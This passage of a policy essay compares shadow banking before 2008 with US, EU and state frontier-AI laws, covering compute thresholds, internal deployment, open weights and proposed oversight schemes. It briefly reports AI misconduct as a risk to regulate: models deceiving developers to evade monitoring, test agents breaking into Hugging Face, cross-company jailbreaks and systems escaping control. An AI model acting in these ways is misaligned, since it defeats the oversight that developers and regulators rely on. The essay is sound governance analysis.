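| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

On this assumption, a threshold of 10²⁵ would stop covering models of that ability after about 15 months, or about 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year. The calculation assumes smooth progress, and two models with the same average score may differ in how dangerous they are. But at any plausible rate of improvement, a fixed threshold would not cover the same level of ability for long.

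Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. More companies will therefore be able to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models lag well behind the best. A fixed threshold can cover these models while missing more capable ones that needed less computation.

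Training compute also leaves out some of what makes a model capable. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. When a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, the state definitions also do not mention the computation spent on the large model. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's Code of Practice lists extra computation when a model is used as a reason to reassess it. But this helps only if the model is already covered.

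### Use inside the company

Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the organisation that developed it, without releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper argue that this can be riskier than selling the same system. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

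Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. But both require large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months.

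Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU framework and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. They found gaps in scope, timing and what regulators can find out.

| Framework | How it covers internal use | Where internal use can escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covers a model that a developer builds into a system for its own use; requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | Requires detailed model reports only on release; developers judge which changes matter |
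| California SB 53 | Risk assessments, quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days and protection for some whistleblowers | No register of developers; no independent check of the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar assessments and summaries, incident reports within 72 hours and a register of large developers | No whistleblower protection; applies only to models with a link to New York; no independent check |
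| AIREA (proposed) | Developers must provide code, data and model weights on request | Its main penalty, a ban on release, means little to a developer that does not plan to release |

The EU entry depends on a legal argument that no court had tested when Kwon and Casper wrote. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". An explanatory passage adds that a company that builds its own general-purpose model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development would not qualify for that exemption.

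The two state laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper regard this as a critical ambiguity, but it matters less than they suggest, because the duties to assess internal risks and send summaries do not depend on the word. A company that reads the word narrowly could delay the review, but it could not leave internal use out of its reports.

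The timing problem is harder to avoid. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further, connects to new tools and gives new tasks every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to count under the company's own rules. The next quarterly summary might mention the change, but by then staff would have used the altered system for weeks. California lets a developer choose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable, whereas New York requires the regulator to agree to one.

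Regulators also have few ways to discover an internal system on their own. Customers complain about a released product and outside researchers test it, but neither sees a model that stays inside the company. AIREA would give the government a right to demand the model, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register helps only partly, because it lists developers but not the systems they run. The lenders in bilateral repo were similarly hard to see in 2007.

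### AI-led research and harm before release

Internal use now includes a substantial part of AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it used its most capable models "extensively internally" for research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). So at least in this case, the company has little room to argue over the undefined word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, but the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

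Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

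In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up dropped to 1.4 times when the researchers included models from other companies, and it provides little evidence about messier work without clear answers. Still, the finding suggests that a company can make rapid progress that neither a compute threshold nor a release date would reveal.

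METR's access was also voluntary and conditional. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The state laws allow similar redactions in published documents, but developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the two disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-led research, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. California and New York require developers to set thresholds like this one but let them decide where the thresholds lie and when a model has crossed one.

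Companies may keep their most capable models internal for some time. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident, which METR later investigated, did harm before any product release. McCandlish said that a rule based only on the 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered it.

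Even with a lower threshold, the state laws might not have required a report. They mostly define a critical safety incident as one that causes death or injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that caused smaller losses could therefore go unreported, however much computation the model had used.

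### After someone modifies or publishes a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control over it after release. The developer can watch for misuse, block a customer or change the safeguards for everyone at once. This control also covers downstream developers, firms that build on someone else's model, if they use the model through those servers.

The original developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on other computers. Two American companies, the coding firm Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, further trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. In ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, cited both companies as examples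 of what open models allow. He stressed that a company can use such a model without sending any data to China. For the same reason, the Chinese developer cannot see or stop what the company does with it.

| Who | What they can still do about a published model |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Warn users or publish a safer version, but not recall existing copies |
| Downstream developer | Add or remove safeguards in its own version, and withdraw that version if it runs it itself |
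| Website that hosts the weights | Remove the file, but not copies that people have downloaded |
| Cloud company | Cut off a customer that uses its computers |
| User with suitable computers | Run or alter the model without anyone's help |

The frontier-model duties in California and New York fall on the original developer, who may have the least control over the model once others modify it. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a smaller firm uses another 10²⁴ to remove its safeguards. On the most natural reading of the state laws, the smaller firm is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use 10²⁶ operations. The wording leaves some doubt, since a model's operation count includes both the original training and later changes.

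The EU has a separate test for companies that modify an existing model. In July 2025 the European Commission suggested in guidelines that such a company be treated as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The smaller firm in this example used about 0.3%. The EU's AI Act also exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

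When an outsider has modified a frontier model, the original developer may say in its incident report what it does not know, according to the governor's signing memo for New York's RAISE Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. The act also lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

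Open models follow the best closed ones fairly closely. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that they trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. With the sixfold annual efficiency gain assumed above, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations six months later using about 4.1 × 10²⁵. It could then publish the weights, and neither state would count the model as a frontier model, even though regulators had required a safety report for the closed model it matched.

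Open weights also have benefits, despite these gaps. Outside researchers can study the model directly, and companies that could not afford to train one can adapt it to their needs.

### The case for the present triggers

Compute is more practical than most measures of danger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only after at least part of the training is done. This lets California's definition cover a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. A company with no such plans can also be fairly sure that the law doesn't apply to it.

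The thresholds also spare small firms, because training above 10²⁶ operations is expensive and the most demanding duties apply only to companies with enough revenue to pay for lawyers and safety staff. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Because a single model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, the laws can cover a leading developer even if most of its models are below it.

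The argument that training compute is easy to measure works better for developers than for regulators. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, and Anthropic's disclosure indicates that outsiders had been guessing too high. An official who relied on public estimates might have wrongly assumed that the law covered some Claude models. Neither state law requires developers to publish each model's compute figure or have someone check it.

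California's lawmakers knew that the threshold could become outdated. The law says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant risk of catastrophe and require more legislation. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify this, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass.

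### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported the bill. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large AI developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also thinks rules should take account of what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

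Sacks opposes the lower figure. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. On 30 November he added that smaller developers would struggle more than wealthy ones to pay for compliance, so the rule could protect established companies from competition.

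He has a good argument about the future. As computing becomes cheaper, a threshold of 10²⁵ will cover more and more companies, many of them far from the frontier. Anthropic is willing to have more of its own models covered, but that doesn't resolve the concern about competition, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over much more revenue than a small one can.

The comparison with today's best models is weaker. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier-advancing models had used less than a tenth of that amount. The current threshold of 10²⁶ would miss those models, while lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover any that used more than that. The EU already uses 10²⁵, so developers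 that sell their largest models in Europe have to deal with that threshold anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about which companies should bear the cost, and a revenue test lets lawmakers decide that separately from the compute threshold. If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ and kept the $500 million test, a start-up above the new threshold would have to report critical incidents and publish a short report when it released a model, but it would not need a full safety framework. The revenue test would still exempt a well-funded lab that had no sales and did not release its best model.

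## How far the comparison between banking and AI oversight holds

The comparison between banking and AI oversight depends on three claims. The first is that lawmakers write rules for the forms of a risk they already know. The second is that the risky activity then moves into other forms, or grows there. The third is that when trouble comes, officials can see less of that activity and have fewer ways to stop it. If these claims are true of AI, laws written around large developers, training compute and product releases could leave a gap like the one banking rules left around conduits, repo and money market funds.

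Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, compares shadow banking before 2008 with AI and digital platforms, stressing how little regulators could see and how slowly they acted. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, finds two other similarities: officials may discover a risk without acting on it, and reviewing one model at a time can miss a danger building up across several companies. Mehta also notes that most AI rules take effect when a company releases a product. Neither writer equates a compute threshold with a bank charter. That comparison is an inference from gaps in the state and European laws, as is the one between a conduit and a capable model below 10²⁶ operations.

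### Rules that follow a forecast

Congress passed the banking laws of 1933 after about 9,100 banks had failed. No AI disaster on that scale preceded the laws in California, New York or the European Union. Lawmakers had to predict which models would be dangerous, and they mostly expected those models to need larger training runs.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe how quickly this forecast became outdated. California's Senate Bill 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which performed better mainly because it reasoned for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed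 many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

The claim about rules therefore holds for AI in a weaker form, because lawmakers acted on an expectation rather than in response to a disaster. They also had less evidence than Congress did in 1933, when it could study thousands of failed banks and a century of state insurance schemes. With so little evidence, it was reasonable for California to start with reporting duties and a yearly review.

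More recent proposals do follow events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations cited the summer's incidents in a letter to the Senate. They asked for measures that would cover much more than a repeat of the Hugging Face attack: binding standards set by the government, and independent checks on models both before companies use them internally and before release.

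### Avoidance or technical change

Banks set up conduits partly to save capital, but AI developers gain much less by staying under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a safety framework with quarterly summaries must cost a large company far less than that. Anthropic also asked for a lower threshold in the year that most of its models fell below the existing one. Avoidance is a less likely explanation for those models than more efficient training.

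The right remedy depends on why an activity falls outside the rules. Higher capital charges would have removed much of banks' reason to sponsor conduits. But penalties for avoidance will not help when an honest developer's best model needs less computation than lawmakers expected.

Training compute would also be hard to redefine. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, to repeat a failed training run, or to let a model keep learning after release. They also imagine a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor with too little computation to be covered. Lawmakers in different states might answer these questions differently, which would give companies some room to choose the calculation that suited them.

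Stricter laws would be more tempting to avoid. If a company needs permission to release a model but not to use it internally, it has a reason to keep the model to itself. The company would lose sales, which limits the temptation, but its staff could still use the model to build better ones. Mehta warns that heavy rules might push some work underground and calls the result "shadow AI".

### Seeing trouble and stopping it

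US bank supervisors knew about conduits, but nobody had full records of bilateral repo. Paech's claim that some $60 trillion of shadow banking took place almost entirely outside regulators' view is therefore too strong for the United States. Oversight of AI is similarly mixed, since California and New York require summaries of internal risks but do not independently check them.

The comparison is weakest on what officials can do once the trouble has started. A believable guarantee can calm a run by changing what lenders expect, as the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds helped to do in 2008. Most AI harms can't be stopped this way. A cyberattack, for example, succeeds or fails regardless of what its victims expect one another to do, so a government promise cannot end it. AI also has no lender of last resort, as Mehta accepts. A central bank can supply almost unlimited cash in a panic,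 but nobody has a comparable tool for an AI system that is spreading out of its developer's control.

The comparison with banking holds less well for AI harms that can't be reversed. A developer can take a faulty model off its own servers, restore an older version and compensate its customers. But it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse the deaths from a biological weapon. Financial safeguards include both preventing failures and rescuing firms afterwards, while safeguards against irreversible AI harms have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

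Competition between developers looks more like a run. A company may cut its testing short because it expects its rivals to release first, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. A limit that everyone believed in could change those expectations. But an insured depositor gains nothing by leaving early, whereas a developer that secretly broke the limit could gain a lead, so someone would have to check that every company complied.

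Companies may also share a weakness. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that works at one company and then also works at others with similar systems. Dealers in 2008 had a similar problem because they held the same kinds of bonds. Paech reports that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, worry that banks and investors could rely on the same few models and all trade the same way at once. In that case AI might worsen an ordinary financial crisis, and central banks could still lend.

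Supervision is harder to copy from finance. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but Mehta notes that AI capability has no equivalent set of accounts and that no market price continuously reflects how safe a developer is. AI also advances over weeks or months, while credit booms usually last years. Paech adds that financial supervisors after 2008 at least agreed on stability as a goal, whereas governments disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's toughest duties for high-risk systems, some of them until 2028. Systems already in use before the new deadlines will be exempt, so the delay also increases the number of systems the rules will never cover.

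### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier AI rules on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the technology, and estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

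A spending test would fix several faults in the present triggers. It would cover a company's small but capable models, and a laboratory with rich investors and no sales. The rules could also deal with risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a stolen algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together. Developers would report regularly on new abilities in anything they were training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model had become a new one.

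The paper cites finance as a precedent for regulating particular firms. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually change after it leaves the factory. But finance is also the best evidence against relying on this approach alone. American banking law already applied mainly to particular firms, and in 2007 and 2008 lenders rushed to pull their money out of firms outside that group.

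Ball and Ramakrishnan answer one form of this objection well. A developer might split $1.2 billion of research spending equally between two subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating firms under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious.

But those tests do not cover independent firms. Savers who moved their money from banks to money market funds did not have to disguise anything, and private credit funds have since taken over much of the riskier lending to companies. An AI firm with a budget of $200 million might build a model that matches an older frontier model, or remove the safeguards from a published one, while staying well below the threshold.

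Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help large numbers of people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who built the model used in an attack.

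Paech prefers rules that treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever the firm's legal form. Such rules would have suited shadow banking, because a firm's accounts show whether it funds long-term assets with short-term debt. An equivalent rule for AI would cover dangerous abilities, which may not be apparent until a model has been at least partly trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if evidence of danger triggered the law, companies would have a reason not to look for it.

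Rules about how people use AI can avoid that problem but become too broad to enforce. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determined who saw the ad. With so many trivial assessments to read, officials could easily miss the few that mattered.

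The state laws already combine tests for the model with tests for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan see such a mixture as a sensible step towards company-based rules, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta would replace a single trigger with a score, borrowing from the Basel III rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposal covers only systems that developers use internally. It estimates how much damage each could do by multiplying three numbers:

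Score = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the model's effective training compute. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act by itself, to 1, for the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

In Mehta's worked example, about 400 researchers use an imaginary Model X, which has many tools and a lasting memory and can write code into a system that feeds the company's products. The company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the regulator gives a range for autonomy and reach.

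| Model X | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Score | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Model X falls into it because the regulator uses the cautious estimate. Using that estimate gives companies a reason to disclose more.

A model in that tier needs at least 1,000 hours of expert testing, weighted by how independent the testers are and how much access they have. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, which come to only 588 after weighting.

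| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The company could make up the missing 412 hours with an equal amount of fully independent testing, if it gave the testers full access. Its own staff would need about 1,370 hours. Model X also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an outside evaluation. All these thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta wants a trial to set real ones.

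Because the score is calculated by multiplication, an isolated model with zero reach scores zero, however capable it is. To avoid this, Mehta sets a small minimum for reach once a model passes a certain level of capability. The paper gives no figure, but with a minimum of 0.05 and autonomy of 0.70, an isolated Model X would score 1.05 × 10²⁵, still only a fifth of the way to the strictest tier. The regulator would recalculate the score when the model gained new connections, but it would have to learn about them first.

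The formula still includes compute, so efficient models may score too low. With Model X's cautious figures for autonomy and reach, a model would need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to enter the strictest tier. Anthropic's models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall below that tier unless the regulator raised their compute figures to allow for better training methods. The word "effective" suggests such an adjustment, but the example doesn't show how to make it. An unchanged model's score would also fall as its rivals became more autonomous, because the other two factors compare a model with the leaders of the industry.

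The other half of the proposal covers what happens after someone finds a danger. Companies and outside researchers would report to a government office, which would pass each report to specialists in areas such as cyberattacks or loss of control, with plans prepared in advance. The office could also notice when the same failure occurs at several companies. This is a sensible response to what happened at Bear Stearns, where supervisors recorded many weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them.

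Mehta leaves released products to a later stage and does not deal with developers that refuse to comply. The scheme would begin as a voluntary trial because the two federal agencies Mehta has in mind cannot compel anyone to report. Companies would have reason to argue for low scores, as banks have done with the risk weights on their assets. Basel's rule-makers responded by barring banks from using their own models to bring their risk-weighted totals below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits, but accepts that precise-looking numbers could give false assurance.

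### Supervisors and embedded evaluators

Continuous supervision relies less on a formula. A large bank's supervisors can ask for almost any document, question staff and follow up on anything that looks odd, without waiting for a new product or the next report. Similar supervision of AI would help with models that change between quarterly reports.

Supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, whereas the SEC had assigned three to each investment bank before the crisis. Teams of the Federal Reserve's size at five to ten AI developers would need 75 to 200 people, many with skills that the developers also want to hire. A national government could afford this, but supervising hundreds of smaller firms in the same way would be impractical, so supervision would leave much the same gap as other rules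 based on company size.

More staff would not guarantee action. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. People who work with a company every day may also come to share its outlook, or hope for a job there. Bank regulators try to limit this by moving staff between firms and making them wait before they can take a job at one. Since 2008, regulators have also examined the same subject at several banks at once, because a team that studies only one bank can miss a danger common to all of them.

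Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a federal law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The law would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the speed of AI development, partly to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

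Such evaluators could see internal models that no customer ever uses. But they could find a problem without having the power to stop it, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can also restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. A legal right of access would fix part of this, but it would also increase the risk of leaks, since more people would know the company's secrets.

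Amodei's proposals also come from a company they would regulate. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

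Amodei's November essay goes further in some respects, saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. A company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is strict enough, but it makes it harder for the company to call the rule unworkable.

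### The federal bills

Members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature | Main weakness |
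|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal use or release | Binding standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | A developer can avoid the approval by not releasing |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards |

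The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the July version also based duties on a developer's size. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

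The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address internal use, because its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also want civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require developers to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit growth in capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

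A limit on growth would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure growth precisely. With estimates as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic, a company just over the limit could reasonably dispute the measurement. Minimum levels of human oversight might be easier to check, though staff can approve an AI system's work without really reading it.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. But courts award damages after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay.

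The 18-month delay is long by the standards of AI. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, by the end of it developers will need about one-fifteenth of the computation they need now to match a given model. Any compute figure Congress wrote into the law now could be badly out of date before most of the law took effect.

The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Paech argues that governments should design emergency procedures in advance, and contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank. Officials had an established way to close Silicon Valley Bank, but even so they decided over a weekend to protect all its depositors. A halt order could work quickly on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about published weights, because the people running copies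 might be anonymous, abroad or unaware of the order.
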